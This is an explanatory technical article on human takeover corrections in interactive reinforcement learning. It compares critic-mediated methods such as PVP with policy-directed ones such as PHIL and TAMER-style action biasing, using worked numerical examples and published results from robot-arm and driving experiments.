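# Human corrections in interactive reinforcement learning: training the critic or training the policy directly

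## Interactive reinforcement learning, critics, policies and human corrections

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot arm or the software driving a car, acts, receives a number rating the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person can take part during training by scoring the agent's actions, comparing recordings of them, or taking over the controls when the agent goes wrong. Researchers still disagree about which part of the agent should learn from these takeovers.

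*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a Franka robot arm to press a bell. The arm has to come down from above because a push from the side tips the bell over. When the tip of the arm drifts sideways during training, an operator steers it back above the button with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and then lets go.

The state is what the arm can sense at one moment: camera images, plus the position, speed and forces at its tip. The action is the small movement it makes next. The policy, or actor, is the network that picks an action in each state. The reward is 1 when the press succeeds and 0 at every other step, which makes it sparse. It doesn't penalise drift itself, so a sideways lunge that works gets the same reward as a clean press. Mo and colleagues found that a policy trained without the operator's preferences tended to make contact quickly, with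 sideways motion close to the button.

### From one reward to a score for every action

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping out at the far end. With γ = 0, only the final step has any value, so an agent further back has no basis for choosing a move. With γ = 1, every move looks equally good, since even a detour reaches the exit eventually. With γ = 0.9, the right moves are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the exit gets nearer, so the shortest path has the highest value.

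Those numbers are values of Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The critic is a network that estimates Q. It learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which takes one recorded step (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) and moves the critic's score towards the Bellman target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would take next, so the target is the reward just received plus the discounted score of that next action. Murphy uses a close variant, with the best available next action in place of the policy's, and follows the scores in the corridor from run to run. After the first run that reaches the exit, only the final move has a score, which is 1. On the second run the move before it gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third the opening move gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because value passes back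 one step at a time, an arm that receives a single 1 at the end can acquire scores for movements it made seconds earlier.

Two updates alternate during training. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, set them out for actions that vary smoothly, such as torques or steering angles. The critic's update reduces its squared error against the target,

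(Q(s, a) − y)²

averaged over a batch of recorded steps. The policy's update changes the policy's weights in whatever direction raises Q(s, π(s)). The slope of Q at the policy's current action gives the direction in which to nudge that action, and the chain rule converts the nudge into a change of weights.

The recorded steps are drawn at random from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. This lets one second of robot time serve many updates and keeps a batch from being a run of nearly identical moments. The critic helps compute its own target, which can make training diverge, so Lillicrap and colleagues compute the target y from slowly changing copies of both networks. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) added a bonus for entropy, roughly the randomness of the policy's choices, so that the agent keeps exploring. The bell-pressing arm uses this version.

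The policy update uses only the critic's slope around the action that the policy already favours. It does not directly use the reward or any human input.

### What a takeover records

When a person overrides the policy, the training software saves an intervention record containing the state, the action the policy had proposed, the corrective action the person executed, the next state and, in systems that use one, a reward. HACO, a system that learns from people who take the wheel in a driving simulator, uses such records (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022, *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*). So does PVP, a method introduced in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023).

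The two actions form a preference pair, which records that a person preferred one to the other in this state. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, call it a "zero-cost" pair because nobody has to answer a question to produce it. The operator still spends time making the correction, but the comparison takes no extra time.

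The system executes only the corrective action, which produces a next state (and a reward, where the system has one), so the critic can learn from it as from any other transition. The rejected sideways movement never runs, so its next state remains unknown. Peng and colleagues point out that a designer cannot simply give the rejected action a reward of −1 and leave the rest to TD learning, because the Bellman target needs the state that the action would have led to. Running the action on real hardware to find that state is hardly an option, since it may be dangerous.

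A critic outputs a value for any action, including the rejected one. But the rejected action's value is either extrapolated from actions that did run or based on a value the designers chose. A value derived from what the person did, without a measured reward, is a proxy value. The pair of actions shows which one the person preferred, but not by how much. The rejected movement might have knocked the bell over or delayed the task by half a second, or the policy might have recovered unaided.

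It can also be unclear which actions the person rejected. At the first step of a takeover, the person is reacting to what the agent was doing. After that, the policy keeps proposing actions that the person usually cannot see, and Peng and colleagues log those too for as long as the person holds the button down. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PHIL, a system that gives the operator a headset showing the policy's next 30 actions, a second and a half of motion, overlaid on the real workspace. The policy keeps predicting while the operator steers. If the operator keeps hold of the controls, PHIL counts the displayed prediction as rejected and pairs it with the 30 actions the robot executed from the same moment. It leaves out the last prediction before release, which the operator evidently accepted. Liu and colleagues instead sample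 a new action from the policy at the takeover state, so the action they label "rejected" may be one that no person rejected.

The timing of corrections raises a further doubt, because people often step in some time after the action that caused the trouble (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*). The human experts in that study delayed without being told to, because some failed to react in time and others waited to see whether the agent would recover.

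A common measure is the intervention rate, the share of training steps that the person controls. Researchers like to see it fall because that suggests the agent needs less help. But the rate can also fall because the person has come to trust the agent and steps in less readily, a change that Zhu and colleagues expect as a policy improves.

### Scores and clips compared with takeovers

Approval signals are the simplest form of human feedback. A person watches and marks an action as right or wrong, but does not suggest a better action or stop a bad one. Because the judged action runs, the data include its consequences, which are missing when a person takes over instead.

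*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made comparisons of longer stretches of behaviour the best-known form of preference learning. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network under which a clip's chance of winning grows with its total predicted reward, and trained the policy on the predicted rewards. Both clips show behaviour that actually happened, but they generally begin from different states. Christiano and colleagues note that this complicates the interpretation of the answers, since a clip may look better only because it started from a better state. In a preference pair from a takeover, the two actions share exactly the same starting state, but only one has a known outcome.

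Clip comparisons also don't identify which actions in a clip led to the person's judgment. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets people compare single actions or whole trajectories and trains the policy on either. For a trajectory, its loss function multiplies the probabilities that the policy assigns to each action, so the credit or blame applies to all the actions together. The paper also shows that the kind of feedback does not determine which network should learn from it.

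Takeovers also differ from ordinary demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to an agent's behaviour that makes it preferable to the original. A demonstration shows good behaviour from scratch, so it contains no comparison unless somebody adds one.

### Copying the corrections: HG-DAgger

The simplest way to use a human takeover is to train the policy to copy the human's actions. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning on recorded actions, but it tends to fail once small errors lead the agent into states that the recordings don't cover. DAgger collects human actions in the states that the learner itself visits. However, at each step it makes a weighted random choice between executing the human's action and the learner's, and people steer badly when their actions take effect only some of the time.

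In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide who is in control. The learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over fully, brings the car back to safety and hands back control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset, and after each round of driving the method retrains the policy on everything collected so far. The researchers tested it on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, starting from 10,000 recorded human actions and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road over the first 5,000 samples. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures. These counts are tiny, and the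 researchers treat them as little more than a reason for further testing.

HG-DAgger has no critic and no reward. It discards the rejected action in each preference pair and ignores the stretches in which the learner drove acceptably alone, so the quality of the corrections limits the quality of the policy. It remains a standard baseline, and in November 2026 Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with it on four real manipulation tasks, with five correction episodes per condition. Average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. PHIL changes the timing of the corrections as well as the loss, so the preference pairs may not account for the whole gain. Beating HG-DAgger shows only that a method can get more out of takeovers than copying does, and it doesn't show whether the preference belongs in the critic or in the policy.

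### Two routes to the policy

In a critic-mediated method, the human's preference changes the critic, and the policy changes only because it follows the critic. In PVP, for example, Peng and colleagues train the critic's score for the corrective action towards +1 and its score for the rejected action towards −1. TD learning then spreads those values to other states, and the policy's update rule stays the same. This approach is attractive because a correction can change the scores of actions taken well before it, including ones where nobody intervened.

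In an actor-directed method the preference appears in the policy's own loss or in its choice of action. PHIL does this without any critic. For each pair it works out how badly the policy fits the corrective sequence A⁺ and how badly it fits the rejected sequence A⁻, using the same imitation loss ℓ that trained the policy in the first place. It then minimises

−log σ( β [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the comparison counts. The loss falls as the policy comes to fit the correction better than the action it replaced. No value estimate stands in between, so an inaccurate critic can do no harm here. The price is that the loss covers only the moments at which somebody took over, and elsewhere everything depends on how the network generalises.

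Many systems combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues' method, PACT, uses the same human takeover to lower some of the critic's targets and to add a term to the policy's loss. OHP-RL trains the policy with a preference loss whose weight depends partly on the critic's scores.

The case for training the policy directly rests on a claim by Mo and colleagues about HACO and PVP. They argue that these methods bring in comparisons mainly through the critic and do not control how the comparisons interact with the task reward, which can "weaken or distort" the preference before it reaches the policy. The claim is plausible, because the policy's update uses so little of the critic, but it comes from the designers of a rival method and needs testing. HACO and PVP also use no task reward in their original form, so any weakening or distortion there must have another cause. A clean test would keep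 the preference pairs, the reward and the rest of the training fixed, and move only the comparison from the critic's loss to the policy's. OHP-RL learns from a task reward and HACO does not, so a difference in success between those two has at least two possible explanations.

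## How a correction can be weakened or reversed before it reaches the policy

Mo and colleagues argue that a critic can weaken or distort a preference, but they don't work out how. A hypothetical example shows four ways this can happen, using calculated numbers rather than experimental results. Suppose an action is a single number from −1 to 1, like a steering command. In some state the agent proposes 0, the person takes over and does 0.6, and the training software labels the person's action +1 and the agent's −1, as in PVP.

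### A correct ranking with the wrong slope

The two labels fix the critic's score at 0 and at 0.6 and leave it free everywhere else. One curve that fits both is

Q(a) = −1 − a + 7.22a²

The critic gives −1 at the policy's current action, a = 0, and +1 (to within a thousandth) at the person's action, a = 0.6, so it has learned to rank the person's action higher. But the policy's update uses only the critic's slope at the current action, which is −1. The policy therefore moves left, away from the person's action. The critic's value keeps rising in that direction and reaches 7.22 at a = −1, so the policy ends up at that limit, an action nobody labelled.

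If the critic fits a straight line through the same two points, Q(a) = −1 + 3.33a, the policy moves toward the correction at 0.6 but overshoots it. The slope is still 3.33 there, so the policy continues to the action limit of 1. The critic would need a peak at 0.6 to hold the policy there, and the two labels don't create one on their own.

If training continues and the policy drifts to −0.4, the person may take over again with 0.6, which adds a label of −1 at −0.4. The parabola through all three points now slopes upwards at 0, but at −0.4, where the policy is, the slope is −1.33, so the policy still moves away from 0.6. A real critic is a neural network that fits thousands of pairs and need not be a parabola. The example therefore shows only that a critic can rank the labelled actions perfectly and still move the policy in the wrong direction, not how often that happens.

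The deterministic policy gradient theorem makes the dependence on slope exact. For a policy that outputs one action per state, the gradient of its expected return with respect to its weights θ is proportional to the average, over the states it visits, of

∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = π(s)

This is the chain rule behind the policy's update, and the level of Q does not appear in it. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, derived a bound from the theorem. If Q is the true value and Q̂ the learned one, the error in the policy's gradient is at most

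L / (1 − γ) × the average of ‖∇a (Q − Q̂)‖ at the policy's own actions

where L limits how fast the policy's action can change with its weights. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere gives a perfect gradient, because a constant has no slope. A critic within 0.01 of the truth everywhere can give a useless one, if its error ripples quickly enough from one action to the next. The bound is a ceiling, so a large slope error permits a bad update without forcing one.

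D'Oro and Jaśkowski also trained a critic on its slope, using a learned model of the environment to estimate the correct slope. On simulated control tasks it learned at least as fast as every baseline, including one that differed only in using an ordinary TD loss. This is fairly direct evidence that slope errors hurt learning in practice, though the tasks involved no human labels. Training on the slope alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the TD error as a second term.

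A policy with some randomness has the same problem. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) points out that soft actor-critic, the version used on the bell-pressing arm, follows the same slope. If the policy spreads its proposals evenly around 0, the slopes of the parabola on either side average −1.

Ordinary TD training does not directly constrain the critic's slope. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, built a test close to the invented case, with one state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward of 1 only in a narrow band around 0.5. The standard critic's scores varied irregularly across the actions, and its slopes were noisy. The true score is flat outside the band, so even a perfect critic would give a policy at 0 no direction. Na and Lee build an average over randomly perturbed actions into the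 Bellman target and estimate the policy's gradient from the critic's scores, without differentiating the critic. This clearly improved results in most of their environments with stepwise rewards. Such averaging smooths out small irregularities in the scores, but it would not remove a broad tilt like the parabola's.

The slope doesn't matter when the agent picks from a list of actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a choice among finitely many candidates depends only on the order of their scores. An agent using the parabola would pick 0.6 over 0, but it would pick −1 if that were also on the list. Even when the critic ranks the labelled pair correctly, the agent may therefore choose a third action over the correction.

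Another answer is to build the right slope into the critic, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *ReF-HIL*, a system for training robot arms. The system uses human data to learn a reference action for each state and a neighbourhood of actions that people tend to use. Inside the neighbourhood, the critic's learned scores apply. Outside it, the score is a base value minus a constant and minus the squared distance to the reference action. If the reference action in the example is 0.6 and 0 lies outside the neighbourhood, the slope at 0 is +1.2 whatever the network has learned. Removing this restriction lowered success on four of five real tasks, by up to 18.3 percentage points, but raised it on gear assembly from 95% to 100%. The restriction also filters the steps the critic learns from, so the slope may not explain the whole effect.

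### Averaging the label with a Bellman target

The label is rarely the only number that a critic has to fit. PVP adds the error on the labels to the TD error, and the person's action, having run, has a Bellman target too. Suppose the policy's action in the next state scores 0.5. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the value that Peng and colleagues use, the target is 0.495. If the two errors count equally, the critic minimises

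(Q − 1)² + (Q − 0.495)²

which puts the score halfway between, at about 0.75. The rejected action has no Bellman target and keeps its −1. The gap between the two actions shrinks from 2 to 1.75.

This loss is mild and limited. As long as scores in the next state stay between −1 and 1, the lowest possible target is −0.99, and its average with the label is 0.005, still well above −1. So without a reward, averaging can shrink this preference but cannot reverse it. The loss should also fade during training. The Bellman target uses the action the policy would take next. Once the policy has learned to continue as the person did, that action scores close to 1 and the target is close to 0.99. Label and target disagree most early in training, when the policy would still choose a bad action in the next state.

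A smaller gap also does little harm by itself, because the gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. It matters when the policy's objective includes a competing term, such as an entropy bonus or an imitation loss.

### A task reward in the same critic

The critic can even reverse the correction when it also learns from a task reward. Suppose the person takes over too late and the corrective step brings a penalty of −5. The Bellman target is then −5 + 0.495, or about −4.5, and its average with the label of +1 is about −1.75. The rejected action stays at −1, so the critic now ranks the agent's action above the person's, and a policy that followed this ranking perfectly would go back to 0. With these numbers, any step reward below about −3.5 reverses the preference.

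MetaDrive, one of the driving simulators in which Peng and colleagues tested PVP, has a penalty of this size. It gives −5 when the car leaves the road and ends the episode there, so no next state contributes to the target and the average comes to −2. When a person takes over too late to keep the car on the road, their action receives this penalty even though the agent's driving had made it unavoidable. Some of the experts in Zhu and colleagues' study did step in late.

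We don't know whether this happened in PVP. Adding the simulator's reward lowered PVP's success in two driving simulators, but Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward fits human preferences poorly, and they don't report whether any rankings flipped. Mo and colleagues evidently thought the danger was real. When they adapted PVP to a robot with a success reward, they cut the label for the person's action to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover, to reduce distortion of the critic.

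A neater fix is to train only the difference between two scores, not their level. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) does this by adding a margin loss to the usual reward-based losses on the same critic. The margin loss is zero once the corrective action scores higher than the alternatives by a set amount. In the example, the critic could satisfy both kinds of loss by scoring the person's action at −4.5 and the rejected action lower by at least that amount, because the rejected action has no target of its own.

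Luo and colleagues observe that a critic can still undervalue human actions even when a method trains their relative ranking, and TD learning then passes the low values on to earlier steps. Their system learns a separate value estimate from successful human data and penalises the critic whenever its value for the reference action falls below that estimate. Without this penalty and the related corrections to the critic, success rates fell on all five tasks, with the largest drop, from 95.0% to 46.7%, on routing two branches of a cable.

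### Rare corrections in large batches

As an agent improves, people step in less, so corrections make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer. If 200 of 20,000 stored steps are corrections, a batch of 100 drawn uniformly contains one correction on average.

How much this matters depends on how well the critic can tell states apart. In the worst case, the critic cannot distinguish the takeover state from the states at many other steps. The agent may have steered at 0 in those states many times without anyone stopping it, and those steps do have Bellman targets, even though the rejected proposal has none. Suppose that each of the two actions has one label and 99 targets of 0.495. The scores settle at 0.50 for the person's action and 0.48 for the agent's. The person's action still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 2, the difference between the labels, to 0.02. If the critic can distinguish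 the states, it can in principle still fit the rare label, and the main effect is that learning takes longer.

Peng et al. describe cars that sometimes failed to pull away at the start of an episode, although the person had shown them how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few stored steps covered it, and steps from the agent's own driving far outnumbered them. To counter this, Peng et al. draw half of every batch from steps with human involvement. Mo et al. and Luo et al. use similar half-and-half batches, so designers now have a routine answer to dilution, but not to the slope problem.

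*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately dilutes corrections. It adds a bonus to the reward at every step where a person intervened and samples uniformly, so the bonus counts for less as interventions become rarer, and the policy ends up learning almost entirely from the task reward. Letting corrections fade like this makes sense only if many of them are poor, and the paper's data suggest that many are.

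### The same correction in the policy's loss

An actor-directed method can drop the critic's labels and add a term to the policy's loss instead:

λ(a − 0.6)²

The term, weighted by λ, is zero at the person's action and grows with distance from it. At a = 0 it pushes the policy towards 0.6 with a strength of 1.2λ. Many such methods also update the policy using a critic trained on the task reward. If the critic's slope at 0 is −3, the policy moves towards the correction only if λ exceeds 2.5. If the slope is −3 everywhere, a λ of 5 takes the policy only to 0.3, halfway to the correction.

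The critic can also outweigh a correction that trains the policy through a direct loss. The balance between the two is easier to inspect, since the designer sets λ, the weight on the direct loss. But the λ that a correction needs depends on the critic's slope, which differs between states and changes during training.

When the critic sets the weight, its errors can affect the policy again. OHP-RL trains its weight towards the logistic function of the score gap, σ(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, policy's current action)). If the critic scored the two actions +1 and −1, the weight would be 0.88. With the reversed scores of −1.75 and −1, it would be 0.32. OHP-RL doesn't train its critic on PVP's labels, so it may not produce these exact scores, but its weight still depends on the critic's scores in this way.

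If λ is large enough for the correction to prevail every time, the opposite problem arises, and the policy copies whatever the person did. To measure the quality of real corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. They scored every action with a reference critic trained separately on each task. The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Intervention actions implied, on average, 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

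These figures may be too harsh. The reference critic is itself a learned network, and it measures only progress towards the goal. It doesn't count the benefit of spending time steering the arm back above the bell to avoid a sideways push. People may also be following a different plan that works equally well, such as grasping from the other side, as Teegavarapu and colleagues point out. Still, a method that treats every correction as correct clearly assumes too much.

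Luo and colleagues tested a strong pull toward the reference action by running their system on the cable-routing task with and without an added squared penalty for departing from that action. The penalty had the same weight as the critic's term. After about 70 minutes, the system succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run. Both versions kept the fence, so the comparison is about a permanent pull, not human guidance in general.

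A weak pull toward the human's corrections can help. In trials with real people, Q-OIL's pull, which has a weight of about 0.1, made learning faster and steadier on the longer of two simulated tasks. Imitation-based methods were competitive with Q-OIL when a simulated expert gave perfect corrections, and Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the corrections were poor.

### What the critic passes back to earlier states

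The pull towards 0.6 gives no direct guidance about the step before the takeover, in which the agent got into trouble, but PVP's critic does. As long as the policy would still output 0 in the takeover state, the next-state score is −1, so the Bellman target for the step before is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99. The target is about −0.98 one step further back and, if the policy would repeat the same moves, still about −0.90 ten steps before the takeover. The critic therefore learns low values for the whole approach, although nobody labelled those steps. TD learning seems to matter a great deal, since PVP's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22% without it.

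But the values passed back change as the policy learns. Once the policy takes the action 0.6 in the takeover state, the target for the step before becomes +0.99, and the move that led into trouble scores almost as high as the correction. This is partly reasonable, since the agent can now recover, but it also removes most of the reason to avoid the trouble. Liu and colleagues' PACT addresses a related problem, in which the mistakes before a takeover get credit for the eventual success.

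Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this backward flow could ruin learning. In a toy task on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread their intervention bonus to every cell the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. A task critic learns from the task reward alone. An optimistic critic learns from the reward plus the bonus b, but takes its next-state value from the task critic:

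y = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′))

The policy follows the optimistic critic, and the bonus stays at the steps where the person intervened. In simulation, success held steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a single-critic version failed at the larger bonuses.

Q-OIL breaks down if the human signal propagates back to earlier states, whereas PVP collapses without that propagation, because only Q-OIL has a task reward. That reward still propagates back through Q-OIL's task critic. If PVP's labels did not propagate, its critic would have no training signal for any other state.

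### Measuring where a correction gets lost

Success rates cannot separate these mechanisms. Two measurements on the stored preference pairs could, with a⁺ for the corrective action and a⁻ for the rejected one:

- **Ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs for which the critic scores the corrective action higher, Q(s, a⁺) > Q(s, a⁻).
- **Policy agreement** is the share for which the policy's present action lies nearer to the corrective action, |π(s) − a⁺| < |π(s) − a⁻|.

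If the critic ranked 90% of pairs correctly but the policy agreed with the person on only 60%, the policy would seem not to be learning some of the corrections the critic had learned, probably because of the critic's slope. If both figures were 60%, the fault would more likely lie in the critic's own training. The parabola ranks actions correctly but leads to a policy that disagrees with the person, while the critic with the −5 penalty gets the ranking itself wrong.

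Policy agreement starts at zero for a new pair, because the policy's action is the rejected one, so it is informative only after further training. It also counts a policy that outputs 1 as agreeing with a correction of 0.6. Some disagreement is desirable, since the policy may find a better action than either one in the pair. It would be best to compare the two measurements pair by pair, because equal percentages can cover different pairs.

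Several studies come close to measuring ranking accuracy. *RankQ* (2026) reports how often different critics score successful actions above deliberately worsened ones, such as noisy or random actions. The critic trained with TD learning alone had the lowest accuracy and improved most slowly. But the worsened actions were artificial, not ones a person had rejected.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) shows why any such report should include the size of the score gap. Its critic ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of candidate actions correctly, but 71% of the quarter with the largest gaps. Using the critic to choose among candidates gave a success rate of 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote. A critic can be useful even if it is little better than chance on most pairs, as long as it orders the important ones correctly.

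The comparison also has to be between actions taken in the same state. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on real robots, warns that a critic can recognise successful trajectories and still fail to choose better actions, since it may only be telling easy states from hard ones. Preference pairs from takeovers avoid this problem because both actions in a pair share a state.

No study of takeovers appears to report both measurements. Peng and colleagues plot the average scores of human and agent actions, but the averages can be well separated even when many individual pairs are in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues compute how far the critic violates each preference, but use the result only as a training signal. Teegavarapu and colleagues report percentages from a reference critic, not from the one that trains the policy. Mo and colleagues report success, intervention rates and completion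 times, and infer from PVP's lower success that passing comparisons through the critic alone is not enough. PVP and OHP-RL already store both actions with their state, so running the critic and the policy once over the saved pairs would give both measurements.

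## TAMER+RL, Advise and COACH: the first comparisons

The argument over whether to train the critic or the policy directly started when researchers compared the two, about a decade before HACO and PVP learned values from driver takeovers. In these early experiments, people approved or disapproved of the agent's moves instead of taking over. The tasks were small, and most of the learners chose from a handful of moves, so we can't conclude much about robot arms from the results.

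### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER, short for Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns from approval alone. The trainer has one button for praise and one for criticism. Each press becomes a label for what the agent has just done, and a regression model, written Ĥ(s, a), learns to predict the label from the state and the action. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

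a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER uses no task reward and no Bellman target. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by arguing that a trainer already has an action's long-term consequences in mind when giving feedback. A chess program rewarded only for the final result has to work out which moves led to it, whereas a trainer can object to a blunder as soon as it happens. On this view, the trainer's feedback is more like a noisy estimate of Q than a reward, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback.

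Knox and Stone had tried TAMER on Tetris and on mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The agents became competent quickly, but many ordinary reinforcement learners overtook them with more training. Human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The task reward avoids these problems because it defines success, but it provides little information at each step. Knox and Stone therefore wanted to combine human feedback with the task reward.

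### Four routes into one learner

Knox and Stone first tried eight ways of feeding a trained Ĥ into a reinforcement learner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they took the four that had worked and tested them on two tasks.

The learner was SARSA(λ), which has a critic and no policy network. It learns Q by TD learning, with a target that uses the next action the agent actually takes, and λ sets how far each update reaches back over recent steps. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally a random one. The four routes differ in where Ĥ enters, with a weight β on its influence:

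- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted approval to the task reward: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
- **Q augmentation** adds it to the critic's score wherever the learner uses that score, including in its updates: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
- **Action biasing** uses the same sum, Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but only when the agent chooses an action.
- **Control sharing** takes the action that Ĥ ranks highest with probability min(β, 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.

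Reward shaping works through the critic, since approval affects behaviour only after the critic has learned from the altered reward. Action biasing and control sharing act directly on the policy, and Q augmentation acts on both the critic and the policy.

Suppose that in mountain car the critic scores accelerating left at −50 and right at −48, while Ĥ gives left 2 and right 0. With β = 2, action biasing compares −46 with −48, so the car goes left. The critic then learns from the true reward of −1 per step. If going left was a mistake, its score falls, and the agent can stop following the advice. Under reward shaping, the same step gives a reward of −1 + 4 = 3. TD learning passes the extra 4 back to earlier states as if it were part of the task's reward, so a car that keeps making approved moves gets more reward by never reaching the goal.

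On mountain car, Knox and Stone used models from two of 19 participants, the best trainer and one near the middle, and ran each condition at least 40 times, with 500 episodes per run. On cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, they used a single model that one of the researchers had trained, with 150 episodes per run. They tested a wide range of β values on both tasks. To succeed fully, a route had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER policy alone, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run.

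Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. On cart pole, Q augmentation also succeeded fully but earned significantly less reward than those two, and reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best β. On mountain car, Q augmentation and reward shaping both improved on SARSA(λ) but beat the TAMER policies only at the end of the run. The methods ranked in the same order in the sweep, with action biasing and control sharing tied for first, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

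Knox and Stone concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", and that techniques do worse the more they alter the critic's updates. They reasoned that people usually want shaping to guide exploration, which reward shaping does only indirectly, by changing the reward. Changing action selection guides exploration immediately and leaves the critic to learn accurate values from experience. Mo and colleagues later made a similar argument about takeovers.

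The earlier experiments show that guidance can disrupt the critic's learning even when it doesn't change the critic directly. If all the Q-values start too high, every action the agent tries loses value. Steering the agent towards approved actions therefore lowers their values first, while the actions the trainer dislikes keep their inflated values. SARSA(λ) on its own did best with high starting values, but nearly every combination with Ĥ did better when the values started low, at about −120, and the 2012 tests kept that setting. The two routes are never wholly separate, because the choice of action affects which data the critic learns from.

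One of the four discarded methods turned Ĥ into a score for states alone, ignoring which action the trainer had approved of, and it had little effect. Knox and Stone took this as a hint that approval mostly gives information about which action is better in a given state, and much less about which states are good. A preference pair from a takeover contains the same kind of information.

### What the ordering can and cannot support

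Mountain car has three actions, so only the order of the critic's scores matters. The agent does not use the critic's slope, which can push a continuous policy in the wrong direction, and it has no separate policy network that could fail to match the critic. Knox and Stone wrote in 2010 that their analysis would not apply to methods that search for a policy without learning Q.

The human influence also faded during training. In the 2010 experiments, its weight shrank by 2% after every episode for action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, leaving 13% after 100 episodes and practically nothing after 500. In 2012 it again shrank after every episode for all the routes except Q augmentation. Q augmentation may have trailed action biasing partly because its weight never shrank. But the weight for reward shaping did shrink, and reward shaping still came last, so this difference can't explain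 the whole ranking.

Fading makes sense if the agent is judged only by task reward, as it was here. But the operator of the bell-pressing arm dislikes sideways lunges that the task reward doesn't penalise, and under action biasing that preference would stop affecting the arm once β had faded to zero. The experiments tested only whether approval helps an agent find reward sooner, not whether a person's preference has a lasting effect.

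Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer could step in at any time. It raises β in states similar to ones where the trainer recently gave feedback, and lets it decay elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing both beat SARSA(λ), but the differences were not statistically significant, and each condition had only three runs, all with one of the researchers as trainer. Knox and Stone warned that control sharing can make an agent switch abruptly between two policies, which makes it harder to give clear feedback.

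### Advise: approval as evidence about the best action

Even action biasing treats approval as a quantity to add to Q, so someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues avoided this conversion in *Policy Shaping* (2013) with Advise, an algorithm that treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in its state.

Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

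C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong", the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If "right" leads by only one label, it gives 0.8, and if "wrong" leads by two, it gives 0.06. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, and the formula gives 0.5 regardless of how many there are.

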